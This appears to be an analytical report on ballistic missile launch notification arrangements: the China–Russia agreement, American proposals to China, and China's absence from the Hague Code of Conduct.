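To measure compliance, an outsider would need a list of the launches the agreement covers and a list of the notices sent. Article 9 keeps the notices confidential. The list of launches is fairly complete for space rockets, because other countries track what reaches orbit, but it is poor for Chinese missiles. Liang (2026) writes in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* that after two Pacific flights in 1980, China aimed all its long-distance tests at targets in western China until 2024. China gave no public notice of many of those tests, and outsiders learned of them only if another country disclosed them.

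Alberque and colleagues instead describe the usual direction as north or north-east. China must notify Russia of launches in all these directions, so the agreement applies mainly to the tests that outsiders know least about. Even if someone showed that China had fired a missile westward without telling Russia, China might have been using one of its two yearly exemptions.

The yearly meetings under Article 10 could provide some indirect evidence if officials discussed them publicly, but the Russian defense ministry did not mention them in its statement on the extension. In February 2026, senior diplomats from the two countries met in Beijing to discuss strategic stability, the balance that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. According to China's Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Hold a New Round of Consultation on Strategic Stability* (2026), they reached "broad common understandings",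 but the short account does not mention launch notices. Little can be concluded from this omission, because defense officials signed both the agreement and its extension and may well discuss it among themselves.

Neither government is known to have complained publicly about a missing or late notice. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence that both sides have complied than it would be between the United States and Russia, because China and Russia have good reason to avoid embarrassing each other. If China had failed to announce a launch, Russia would probably have raised it in private.

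Russia's decision to renew is better evidence of China's compliance. Russia has satellites and radars that can detect Chinese launches, so by 2020 it could compare ten years of its own observations with the notices it had received. It had pressed for the agreement because it wanted to know about those launches. If China had routinely failed to report them, Russia would have had less reason to commit itself to sending notices for another ten years and put the protocol through parliament. Moscow might still have renewed a disappointing agreement for the sake of good relations. China has probably sent Russia most of the notices it owed, but nobody outside the two governments can say how punctual or complete they were.

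### Whether Russia knew of the Pacific launches

The agreement did not cover China's missile launches into the Pacific in September 2024 and July 2026, so if China notified Russia of them, it did more than the agreement required.

A Kremlin statement suggests but does not confirm that China warned Russia of its 2024 missile launch. On the day of the launch, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia respected China's right to test missiles and that the two countries had "the necessary exchange of information", including between their defense ministries, according to TASS's *Testing intercontinental missiles is China's sovereign right* (2024). Peskov may have meant that China had warned Russia of this launch, or only that the two militaries talk regularly.

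Peskov has been more direct about American launches. In November 2025 he confirmed that the United States had notified Russia before a Minuteman III test (CGTN 2025, citing Interfax). The contrast may mean that Russia received no such notice from China in 2024. It could also mean that Peskov was being cautious, because Russia has promised to keep Chinese notices confidential, even if that promise did not strictly apply to a voluntary notice.

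Less evidence is available for 2026. *China's missile test, joint drills with Russia not aimed at any country* (Teslova, 2026) reports that after the July launch, Peskov again called testing China's sovereign right and said that China threatened nobody. His reported remarks did not mention a notice, but they concerned whether the test was aimed at anyone, so the omission proves little about whether China gave one.

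Russia probably had some warning of the launch. A joint Chinese–Russian naval exercise opened that day at Qingdao, on China's eastern coast. The missile flew from the South China Sea, far to the south, but *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) notes that navigational warnings suggested China had also considered a launch from the Bohai Sea, close to Qingdao. China would have had a practical reason to tell its Russian guests about a missile that might rise nearby, though the public warnings may have been enough to keep their ships clear. Rodgers and colleagues found no confirmation that Russia took part in the test, but it could have known of the launch beforehand without taking part.

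Russia was also not among the 41 governments that issued a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026 complaining about inadequate notice of missile tests in the Pacific. Its absence does not show that it had received better notice, because the statement's signatories included the United States, and Russia was unlikely to join the United States in criticizing China, whatever it had known.

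### Russian help with early warning

In October 2019, at a conference in Sochi, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a missile attack warning system. He said the system would greatly strengthen China's defenses and that only the United States and Russia had one at the time. The head of Vympel, a Russian company that designs warning systems, confirmed that the company was working on the project but said confidentiality agreements prevented him from giving details.

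Little has become public about the Russian contribution since then. In its April 2026 national report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's Foreign Ministry wrote that the country was improving its "strategic early warning" and rapid response. The government had used almost the same words in the 2025 white paper. Neither passage mentions Russian help, but this does not show that the help has ended, because governments rarely disclose that they depend on foreigners for something so sensitive. It remains unclear how much of the Chinese system is Russian work.

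Better sensors make Russia's notices more useful to China. A country that cannot detect a distant launch will not mistake it for an attack while the missile is in the air. Warning satellites and radars make that mistake possible, and notice of a Russian test helps Chinese officers avoid it. In 2009 the exchange mainly protected Russia from false alarms, but it increasingly protects China too as China's warning system improves.

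The value of a notice also depends on what China would do after an alarm. In the April 2026 report, the government wrote that its nuclear forces keep a "moderate level of alert" in normal times and prepare to strike back when the country is under nuclear threat. A false alarm would be more dangerous if better warning encouraged commanders to consider launching before the missile arrives, instead of planning to wait until a warhead has landed, because they would have only minutes to discover that the alarm was false.

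A warning system also lets China check whether Russia is keeping the agreement. If Putin was right that only two countries had such a system in 2019, China had limited means of detecting unannounced Russian launches during the agreement's first ten years. China's lack of complaints in that period is therefore particularly weak evidence that Russia complied. A lack of complaints should become somewhat stronger evidence as China's sensors improve, at least for launches that Russia must announce.

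Helping to build a warning system takes more trust than sending a notice, which covers a single launch and is no longer sensitive once the missile has flown. By helping to design China's system, Russia might learn what it can and cannot see, and Russia was also helping a neighbor to detect Russian missiles. Both governments accepted these risks, which suggests that by 2020 the launch agreement was part of a much closer military relationship. But they had signed the agreement ten years before Putin's announcement, so it did not depend on the warning project. The project may have made the extension easier to agree, though no official is known to have linked the two.

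China and Russia have not announced any arrangement to share what their sensors detect, despite Russia's help in building China's missile-warning system. Without one, each side must compare the other's launch notices with its own observations. The United States and Russia planned to exchange such sensor data at a joint center in Moscow, but the center never opened.

### The next expiry

The agreement will expire on 16 December 2030 unless the two governments extend it again. The 2020 protocol entered into force 351 days after it was signed. At the same pace, they would have to sign the next one by the end of December 2029 to avoid another gap between expiry and ratification. They might negotiate it at one of their yearly meetings. They could instead sign at the last moment again and rely on provisional application, if that is what they did in 2020.

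Neither government has clearly signaled what it intends to do. In May 2025 they issued a long declaration on nuclear and missile issues, the *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Foreign Ministry. They promised to deepen their "practical cooperation" on strategic stability but did not mention the launch agreement or the warning system. They used much of it to criticize American missile defense and the basing of missiles abroad, so they may have left out the agreement and the warning system only because the declaration was mainly about other countries' conduct.

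If relations between China and Russia stay as they are, another extension of the launch agreement is more likely than not. When Putin visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to extend their 2001 friendship treaty, according to Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026). That treaty includes their pledge not to target nuclear missiles at each other. The launch agreement needs its own protocol to be extended, but a government that planned to let the notices lapse would be unlikely to renew the broader pledge first. China would gain more from another extension than it did from the first as its warning system improves.

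## American proposals for an agreement with China

American officials have wanted launch notices from China since at least November 2014, when the White House publicly named them as a goal. They proposed the idea to Chinese officials at an arms control meeting in November 2023 and said six months later that they had received no substantive reply. Neither government has published a draft agreement. The most detailed proposed terms come from experts outside government.

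### Before 2014

By 2014 China and the United States had several channels for military contact, but none covered missile launches. They set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defense ministries in 2008. A maritime agreement of January 1998 required regular meetings about safety at sea but, according to Alberque and colleagues, very little else.

Washington also tried to start official talks on nuclear weapons. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the Chinese army, recounts the attempts in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection of American and Chinese essays. In 2006 President George W. Bush suggested to President Hu Jintao that the commander of China's missile force visit the United States and begin a dialogue with his American counterpart. In April 2008 the two defense ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon. They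 agreed on a second, but China postponed it later that year after the Pentagon decided to sell arms to Taiwan, and it never took place.

Putin told Bush in Sochi that April that Russia was negotiating a launch notification agreement with China, so Bush knew that China might accept one. It is unclear whether his administration then asked China for a similar agreement. The earliest known American document that names launch notifications as a goal with China dates from November 2014.

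The idea seems to have reached China earlier. *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* (Lawrence, Leggett and Morrison, 2014), a Congressional Research Service paper dated 13 November 2014, noted that "some commentators" had called for such an agreement and that China had "so far been wary of the idea". This implies that somebody in China had already heard the suggestion and reacted to it, but it does not show that the American government had made it.

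The suggestion of a launch notification agreement may have come up at unofficial meetings on nuclear policy between American and Chinese experts. They met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Serving officials attended in a private capacity, and the Pentagon spent about $5 million on the series. Nicholas Cosmas, Meicen Sun and John Warden proposed an agreement in *US-China Need a Missile Launch Notification Deal*, published in The Diplomat in October 2014. They drew on the Hawaii meeting held that June.

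One American proposal would have required each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch location and impact area of every ICBM and SLBM launch. It also covered long-range conventional weapons and missile defense interceptors. Including interceptors would have given China something in return, since Chinese participants in the unofficial talks had repeatedly raised American missile defense as a concern. Both countries would have had to promise not to pass notices on, because China would worry that its launch plans might reach Japan, and the United States that its own might reach North Korea.

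The three writers claimed as a benefit that advance notice would help each side's sensors identify the characteristics of particular missiles. This would probably have discouraged China, because the United States had far better sensors and would have learned more from a Chinese notice than China would have from an American one. The writers acknowledged this imbalance but thought that the lower risk of miscalculation outweighed it. As a first step, they suggested notices sent only after a launch, which would at least have given the other side no time to position its ships and aircraft.

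### The 2014 memorandum

China first proposed the framework to which Washington hoped to add launch notices. In June 2013 President Xi Jinping suggested to President Barack Obama that their armed forces notify each other of major military operations and agree on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to People's Daily's *Defense Ministry hails China-U.S. military mutual trust mechanisms* (2014). The two defense ministries held about a dozen rounds of talks and concluded a memorandum on each subject. They signed the notification memorandum on 31 October and 4 November 2014, days before Obama's state visit to Beijing.

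The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) does not oblige either country to announce any military activity. The two ministries affirm only an "aspiration to establish a voluntary foundation" for such notices, say what they "should" or "intend to" do, and never define a major military activity. The memorandum has no expiry date, but either side may end it in writing at any time, whereas a party to the American–Soviet launch agreement of 1988 has to give a year's notice.

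The memorandum has two annexes. Annex I covers developments in security policy and strategy. The two ministries intend to brief each other on speeches, defense white papers and similar publications, and may do so before or at the same time as the public release. At best, each side sees a document shortly before the public does. Either side may also ask to meet the authors.

Annex II covers the observation of military exercises. A country inviting observers should do so in writing at least eight weeks ahead. The host decides what the observers see, and neither country has to invite the other. This procedure suits exercises planned months in advance much better than missile tests, whose dates can slip with the weather.

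The memorandum contains many of the provisions that a launch agreement would need. It names an office on each side to send and receive notices. Once a year, colonel-level officers should exchange written lists of the previous twelve months' notices and then meet to review them. Neither side may show a notice to a third country without the other's written approval. China's agreement with Russia has a similar yearly meeting and secrecy rule. To add missile launches, the two ministries would have needed a third annex specifying which missiles counted, how far ahead to give notice and what each notice should include. The memorandum allows new annexes if both sides consent.

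In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014), issued at the end of the visit, the Obama administration announced that it would "prioritize completing a mechanism" for launch notices, to be added as an annex. China did not join this pledge, and the two governments had jointly committed only to developing both memoranda further.

The word "completing" could mean that negotiators had already begun work on a launch annex, or it could be loose drafting. In the next sentence the White House made "developing" an annex on encounters between aircraft a priority, and the two countries finished that annex first.

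### What the two countries added in 2015

On 18 September 2015, defense officials signed two further annexes, one on encounters in the air and one on notification of a military crisis (China Daily, *China, US seal deals on defense*, 2015). The crisis annex sets out how the two ministries should use their telephone line in an emergency. An American officer could use the line to ask about a Chinese missile already in flight, if Chinese officials answered, but the annex does not require China to give notice before a launch.

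A week later Xi visited Washington, and each government published a list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) describe the new annexes in almost identical words, and both record that the two sides would continue to discuss additional annexes on notification. The *Fact Sheet* adds in the same sentence that the United States was "prioritizing completion" of a mechanism for notification of ballistic missile launches. The corresponding Chinese sentence omits this and continues with disaster relief, piracy and peacekeeping.

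The two governments had evidently agreed on most of the wording, and the United States added the clause on missiles. China had promised to keep discussing annexes but had not accepted that one of them should cover launches. American officials very probably raised the subject in those talks, since they had announced it as a priority two years in a row. It is not known whether they gave China a draft.

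The annex on aircraft was also difficult, and Lawrence and colleagues had warned that disputes over American reconnaissance flights near China's coast could delay it, but the two sides finished it within a year. Lack of time therefore does not explain the missing annex on missile launches. China had agreed in the second memorandum to complete the aircraft annex in 2015, but it had made no such promise about missile launches.

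A launch annex signed by China would still have been much weaker than its agreement with Russia, because notices under the memorandum would have remained voluntary. Experience with the companion memorandum on encounters is discouraging. According to Alberque and colleagues, China refused to apply that memorandum's rules in parts of the South China Sea that it claims, and by 2019 it had stopped answering American requests for briefings on it. A launch annex might still have been useful, since a voluntary notice can prevent a false alarm just as well as a compulsory one, but American officers could not have inferred much when China sent no notice.

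### Eight years without progress

The military talks that could have produced a launch annex became less regular after 2015. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced a strategic dialogue with a diplomatic and security dialogue, which met for the second and last time in 2018. The two militaries set up a working group on crisis communications in 2020, but China canceled it the following year. China cut off nearly all military contact in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

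By then, American officials from both parties had concluded that China did not want agreements of this kind. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official early in the first Trump administration, called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" towards the risk-reduction measures that Washington and Moscow had developed. Frank Klotz, who had worked on nuclear policy under Obama, thought much the same. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes both men as examples of a common American view. Their remarks were about formal talks and risk reduction in general, so they do not show how China responded to any particular proposal on launches.

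In December 2020 the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a research institute in Washington, published five proposals for reducing nuclear risks, including a launch notification agreement between China, Russia and the United States that would cover both ballistic missiles and space launches. China already had to notify Russia of every space launch, so for those launches the agreement would only have required it to notify the United States as well. In 2023 the Biden administration's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, suggested a broader version that would include all five recognized nuclear powers, Breaking Defense reported.

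### The talks of November 2023

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of the arms control department in China's Foreign Ministry. It was the first meeting of its kind in nearly five years. According to American officials, the United States proposed measures in three areas. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) lists these as missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space.

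A State Department spokesperson later described the first measure as pre-launch notification of "strategic ballistic missile test launches". In American usage, strategic ballistic missiles are normally ICBMs and SLBMs, the types covered by the 1988 agreement with Moscow. The wording excludes space rockets and, apparently, China's many shorter-range missiles. American officials have not said how much notice they asked for or what a notice would have contained.

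This went further than the statements of 2014 and 2015. American officials proposed a specific measure to the responsible Chinese official and waited for an answer, which makes it the clearest known case of an official American offer. However, it was an offer to negotiate, and the officials called the three measures "suggested options". They may have handed over a text, but nobody has said so.

Days after the meeting, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume military contacts and encouraged further arms control talks. In January 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official at the White House, said the administration was "still waiting to see" whether China would respond to its ideas. By 1 May the State Department's spokesperson had said that China had declined a second meeting and had "not provided a substantive response" (Hammer, 2024, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear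 arms control*). Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins repeated this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 May.

Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, responded publicly by telling the United States to "stop its megaphone diplomacy" and saying that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep cuts. He did not address launch notices. The American proposal asked for a day's warning and would not have limited any country's arsenal, so his answer would better suit a demand for arms reductions. It is consistent with a policy of refusing all nuclear arrangements with Washington until the gap in weapons has narrowed. Cosmas, Sun and Warden had heard a similar argument ten years earlier, when Chinese experts told Americans that China, as the weaker power, was not yet ready for official nuclear talks.

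China made its own proposal in February 2024, when its Foreign Ministry's top arms control official called on the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as China has done. When a senator asked Jenkins about this in May, she said that the administration's departments would have to consider it together, and she questioned how China's pledge fitted with its nuclear buildup. Each government was criticizing or avoiding a proposal that the other considered more important. China's proposal asked for much more, because a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would change American war plans and worry American allies, while launch notices would only add a recipient to messages the United States already sends to Moscow.

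China was still holding some talks with the United States. Its diplomats met American officials in Geneva on 14 May to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence, and the two countries' defense ministers met in Singapore on 31 May.

### The suspension of July 2024

China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). It had cited the same reason when it postponed the nuclear seminar in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, the Chinese military has also blamed earlier breaks in contact on American reconnaissance flights and on a law passed for the 2000 budget year that restricts what the Pentagon may share with it.

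China's stated reason for the suspension, US arms sales to Taiwan, cannot fully explain its silence on launch notices. China had declined a second meeting by the start of May, at least two months before it announced the suspension. The United States has sold arms to Taiwan for decades, so resentment over those sales may have influenced the earlier refusal too. Even so, negotiations had not really begun when China suspended them.

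In September 2024, two months after the suspension, China still warned the United States before firing an ICBM into the Pacific. That November, a Pentagon official welcomed the warning but said an agreement would be "even better", Azernews reported. The two militaries had by then revived their working group on crisis communications, which met in October. None of this led to talks on a launch agreement before Biden left office.

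### The meetings of 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Two weeks earlier, on 29 April, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw had told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States had given "detailed proposals to Russia and China". He said they concerned first steps on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing". Yeaw did not mention launch notices, though they could fall under transparency or risk reduction. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that they could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

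Trump told reporters on the flight home from the summit that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response", though he did not claim that anyone had committed to anything. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. Both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but China applied the phrase to politics and trade as much as to weapons. Davenport reports no discussion of launch notices.

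Officials may have raised the subject in a side meeting, since a measure this technical might not reach the presidents. But if Xi had agreed to exchange launch notices, Trump would have had strong reason to announce it.

In July a State Department official criticized China for testing a submarine-launched missile without joining a "regularized mechanism" for launch notices, according to The Washington Times (2026). Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reported that the United States joined the 41-country appeal for 24 hours' warning in August. Both statements show that Washington still wanted regular notices from China, but neither contained terms for a bilateral agreement.

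Trump had invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, and the two leaders were also due to attend summits in Shenzhen in November and Miami in December. The two countries did not reach a launch notification agreement during the September visit, and it is unclear whether anyone raised the subject.

### What an agreement might contain

The most concrete recent outline comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group in Washington. In *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, Maloney (2024) recommended that the incoming administration draft an agreement covering missiles with a range of 2,000 km or more. The proposal has nearly the same range threshold as China's agreement with Russia but differs in most other respects. It lists the main terms for the State Department to turn into a treaty text, so it leaves more unsettled than the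 agreement with Russia does.

| Term | China–Russia agreement | Maloney's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Missile range | Above 2,000 km | 2,000 km or more |
| Direction of launch | Four listed directions for each country | Any |
| Space rockets | All | Not included |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Launch and impact areas | Yes | Yes |
| Post-launch notification | Within 48 hours | Not included |
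| Launches exempt from notice | Two a year for each country | None |
| Confidentiality | Required | Not specified |

Maloney's terms would require far more of China than of the United States. The American missiles they cover are mostly ICBMs and SLBMs, and the United States already announces those launches to Russia. China also has many land-based missiles with ranges between 2,000 and 5,500 km, so most of the new notices would come from China. These missiles matter to the United States because some can reach its bases on Guam.

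The memo is inconsistent about which missiles the agreement would cover. Maloney first calls for notice of all "strategic" ballistic missile launches but later sets a range threshold of 2,000 km. The narrower definition would make the agreement similar to the 2023 American offer and easier for China to accept.

An agreement covering launches in every direction would require China to tell the United States about missiles flying east or south, including every long-range test into the Pacific. China does not have to report these launches to Russia. It would also lose the two exemptions a year that its agreement with Russia allows.

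The outline would require less of China on space launches, which may be a mistake. China must already notify Russia of all its space launches, so these might be the easiest place to start. Post-launch notifications would also be useful, and Cosmas, Sun and Warden had seen them as a way to build confidence before a full agreement.

Maloney suggested that the assistant secretary of state present the draft to the head of the arms control department in China's Foreign Ministry, since those two offices had met in November 2023. However, a senior Chinese military officer signed the agreement with Russia, and the 2014 memorandum names the Chinese defense ministry as the office for notices. A draft that went only to the diplomats might therefore not reach the people who control the missiles, although the military talks of 2014 and 2015 did not produce an agreement either. Maloney also proposed that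 the United States notify China of all its own ballistic missile tests, which it could do without anyone's consent, even if China did not reciprocate.

A more modest approach would offer China the terms it already has with Russia. The four directions on China's list, from west round to north-east, include the shortest routes to the American mainland. The path from Beijing to Washington starts about ten degrees east of north, and the path to Los Angeles starts roughly north-east. If China accepted the same list for the United States, it would have to announce the launches that could look most like an attack on the mainland, and it would disclose nothing that it does not already have to tell Russia. But the information would go to its main military rival, which may matter more to China than the content. The agreement would also not cover missiles heading towards Hawaii and Guam, or the Pacific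 tests that prompted the American complaints in 2026.

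## The Hague Code and the five-power proposals

China and the United States could exchange launch notices without a bilateral agreement. China could join the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, to which the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom all belong. Alternatively, these five countries, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states and diplomats call the P5, could make an arrangement among themselves, as Washington suggested in June 2023. China has stayed out of the Code since 2002, and the five countries have not agreed on an arrangement.

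### What members of the Code promise

Ninety-three states adopted the Code in The Hague on 25 November 2002. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, so no parliament has to ratify it. A state joins by sending a diplomatic note to the Austrian foreign ministry, according to nonproliferation.eu's *About HCoC*, a page from an EU-funded project that promotes the Code. Austria also runs the online platform where members post their documents. NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCoC)* notes that the Code has no inspections and no sanctions for breaking it.

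The full text of the Hague Code appears in nonproliferation.eu's *Key documents about the HCoC* (2021). Members agree to notify one another before launching ballistic missiles or space launch vehicles. A notice should give the generic class of the rocket, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Each year, members also outline their missile and space launch policies and report how many rockets of each class they launched the year before.

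Unlike the 1988 American–Soviet agreement, the Code does not ask for the area of impact, which is an important omission. A recipient learns that a missile will head south-east from a certain coast, but has to rely on hazard notices to find out where it will come down. The Code also sets no maximum length for the launch window, whereas notices under the 1988 agreement and China's agreement with Russia expire after a fixed number of days. However, the Code applies to launches in every direction, includes space rockets and has no yearly exemptions.

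The Code does not define a ballistic missile or set a minimum range, so each member can decide which missiles are worth announcing. Read literally, its reference to "launches and test flights" also covers missiles fired in war, but members do not seem to expect notice of those. In its *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026), the European Union condemned Russia, a member, for firing 13 ballistic missiles and an Oreshnik at Ukraine in early January. It called such attacks a breach of international law but did not complain that Russia had failed to announce them.

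Who receives the notices probably matters more to China than any of these details. Russia must keep China's notices to itself, but a notice under the Code goes to every member, including Japan, India and the Philippines.

### The number of members and the 24-hour rule

The best-supported figure for the Code's membership is 145, though recent reports also give 140 and 154. Qatar became the 145th member on 11 March 2024, according to the list of accession dates in nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026), and the project's note on the joint statement of August 2026 also gives 145. Rodgers and colleagues used 140 in July 2026, but that figure has been out of date since at least January 2020. The list of accessions does not support 154.

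The text of the Code sets no deadline for launch notices, although Rodgers and colleagues also write that members must give notice at least 24 hours before a launch, as does Kommersant. According to the project's note, members should announce launches as early as possible, but there is "no clear deadline set". Members could have agreed on 24 hours at their annual meetings, which can adopt procedures for notices, but the note suggests that they never did.

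The 24-hour standard almost certainly comes from the bilateral agreements, since the 1988 agreement and the one between China and Russia both require it. The 41 states that appealed for notices in August 2026 added this deadline to the Code's four items of information, so someone who read only their statement could easily think the deadline came from the Code too.

Australia received about 23 hours' notice of China's missile test in July 2026, which would not have broken the Hague Code even if China had been a member. The United States received only a few hours' notice, which would have fallen well short of the Code's "as early as possible" wording but would be hard to call a legal violation.

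### China's reasons for staying out

Chinese officials have said little about the Code. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) found only two Foreign Ministry statements on it. In 2004 China said that it agreed with the Code's aim and had taken part in discussions of the draft, but had not joined because "some of China's concerns", which it did not name, remained unsolved. It added that the United Nations should play its full part in efforts against missile proliferation. In 2011 China said that its policy was in line with the Code's principles and purposes, but again did not explain why it had stayed out.

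Alberque and colleagues give a fuller list of Chinese officials' objections: that established missile powers largely developed the Code, that it neglects the interests of developing countries with space programs, and that the subject belongs in the United Nations. Their source is the 2021 study, which documents only the point about the United Nations as an official position. Bondaz and colleagues report, based on an interview, that China shares a view common in Brazil and Indonesia that the Code is a cartel denying emerging countries access to launch technology. The rest of the list may well reflect what Chinese diplomats say in private, but it is not published Chinese policy.

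The complaint about who wrote the Code is weaker than it was in 2002. By its own account, China had a chance to influence the draft, though it evidently did not get what it wanted. Most of the 145 members have no long-range missiles. Recent chairs have come from Nigeria, Chile, Uruguay and Jordan, and nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) names Ghana's ambassador as the next. Members take all decisions by consensus, so a chair has limited power. As a member, China could block any change it disliked, including a firm 24-hour deadline, but any other member could block a revision that China wanted.

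The Code's text partly supports the complaint about space programs. Members commit to a 1996 UN declaration on space cooperation that pays particular attention to developing countries, and recognize that no state should be excluded from the peaceful benefits of space. But they promise "necessary vigilance" when considering help for another country's space launch program, since such a program could conceal work on missiles. The Code offers no technical help in return. A developing country that wants foreign help building a satellite launcher could reasonably worry that members will be more hesitant to give it.

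China carried out 39 space launches in 2020, more than twice as many as Russia, and is far more likely to supply rocket technology than to ask for it. The vigilance clause would therefore apply to China's own exports. Bondaz and colleagues write that China has stayed out partly because it is concerned about tighter control of missile technology transfers. In 2004 the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate limits on missile exports, rejected China's application to join, partly because of its export record. China fears that the Code could come to be equated with that group. The Code does not list restricted goods, but its clauses on assistance address the same problem.

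China is right that the Code is outside the United Nations. Its members run it, and the General Assembly can only recommend that others join. But the Assembly has endorsed the Code repeatedly since 2004. China voted for the first three resolutions, in 2004, 2005 and 2008, then abstained on all six from 2010 to 2020. In 2020, 176 states voted in favor, 33 more than had joined the Code, while China abstained along with nine others, including Syria and Pakistan. The Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by 172 votes to 2 with 10 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024). If China's main concern had been the lack of UN backing, its support would probably have grown as the Assembly kept endorsing the Code. Instead, China went from voting in favor to abstaining, and Bondaz and colleagues found no official explanation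 for the change.

Bondaz and colleagues think the more important reasons are ones China has not stated, above all its reluctance to disclose which missiles it has and tests. They cite American government figures of about 100 Chinese missile tests in 2019 and 220 in 2020. If China had announced every test in 2020, it would have sent a notice about every 40 hours, and its annual declaration would have shown how many more tests it conducted than any other country. It could have announced far fewer, since the Code leaves the definition of a missile open. Members also vary widely in how much they disclose in their annual declarations, and the Code does not formally oblige a state to reveal secret information. Bondaz and colleagues suggest that other members might press China to say more.

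The Code also calls for "maximum possible restraint" in developing and deploying missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and for reductions where possible. China's nuclear arsenal has grown from about 200 weapons to more than 600 in six years, according to Rodgers and colleagues. If China joined, its critics could cite this clause, but the clause would be unlikely to slow the buildup. The United States and Russia have both accepted it and still have far larger arsenals.

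Chinese scholars have hardly discussed any of this. Bondaz and colleagues found that China's main academic database did not list the Code as a term. In one of the few articles they found, from 2013, two Shanghai researchers dismissed the Code as useless because it was not legally binding and lacked countries such as Brazil and India, which joined three years later. Their criticism that the Code is too weak is also hard to reconcile with the idea that China stays out because joining would be too burdensome.

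### The members' own record

Several members took years to do what they had promised. The United States was one of the 93 founding members but began sending pre-launch notifications under the Code only in 2010. Russia suspended its notifications in 2008. The Code had grown to 128 members by February 2008, according to the US State Department's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, but for a time neither of the two largest missile powers sent the notices for which it is now best known.

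Washington and Moscow were still notifying each other under the 1988 agreement, which supports the conclusion of Alberque and colleagues that bilateral agreements are more durable than multilateral ones. One likely reason is that when only two countries exchange notices, each can see immediately if the other stops, and can stop too. When a member of the Code sends no notices, more than a hundred other members go without them, but most of those have no missiles of their own to announce and few means of detecting a launch.

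Compliance seems to have improved, though it is hard to tell by how much. The project's note of August 2026 describes the United States and Russia as meeting their obligations under the Code alongside the 1988 agreement. The project exists to promote the Code, so its favorable account deserves some caution. Alberque and colleagues still rate compliance as low, even among long-standing members, but do not give figures. Outsiders cannot check compliance themselves because only members can see the notices.

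When China signed its agreement with Russia in October 2009, the United States did not yet announce its launches under the Code. China had a good argument against joining, since it would have had to announce its launches to a country that did not do the same. China is not known to have used this argument in public, and it lost its force in 2010, when the United States changed its policy. China stopped voting for the Code at the United Nations that same year, so the American change did not bring it any closer to joining.

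This history weakens the complaint that China ignores a well-established practice, especially when the complaint relies on a deadline that the Code does not contain. Rodgers and colleagues write that China "has not ratified" the Code, which implies that it signed and then failed to follow through, but the Code does not require ratification. Critics have a stronger case when they say that China refuses a modest promise that 145 other states have made. If a member stops sending notices, other states can still hold it to the rule it accepted. They cannot do this with China, whose disarmament ambassador pointed out in August 2026 that neither the Code nor China's earlier voluntary notices bound it.

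### The five-power proposal

In 1971, American officials considered bringing China into five-power talks on nuclear risks, but they dropped the idea because they expected that China would feel under pressure and might use a meeting to divide the other four. The Soviet Union then proposed five-power nuclear talks, and China refused. The present P5 meetings began in London in 2009 on a British initiative. According to Rodgers and colleagues, the United States, France and the United Kingdom have since used them to urge China to join the Code.

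China has readily joined general declarations at these meetings. In January 2022 all five leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Alberque and colleagues report that China has not opposed discussing launch notices in principle but has generally avoided committing to send them routinely. They also report that Chinese officials have sometimes argued for making notices part of a wider arms control package that deals with the imbalance between the nuclear powers. Their account relies on conversations with participants and on unofficial dialogues, so it is good evidence of the general attitude in these discussions but not of a formal Chinese position.

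In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for a multilateral system of launch notices that would start with the five powers, as Kommersant noted in its report on the 2026 dispute. No detailed terms are publicly known. The proposal could have meant the same notices that Code members already send, or something closer to the 1988 agreement, with a fixed deadline and impact areas. The second version would have required China to disclose more.

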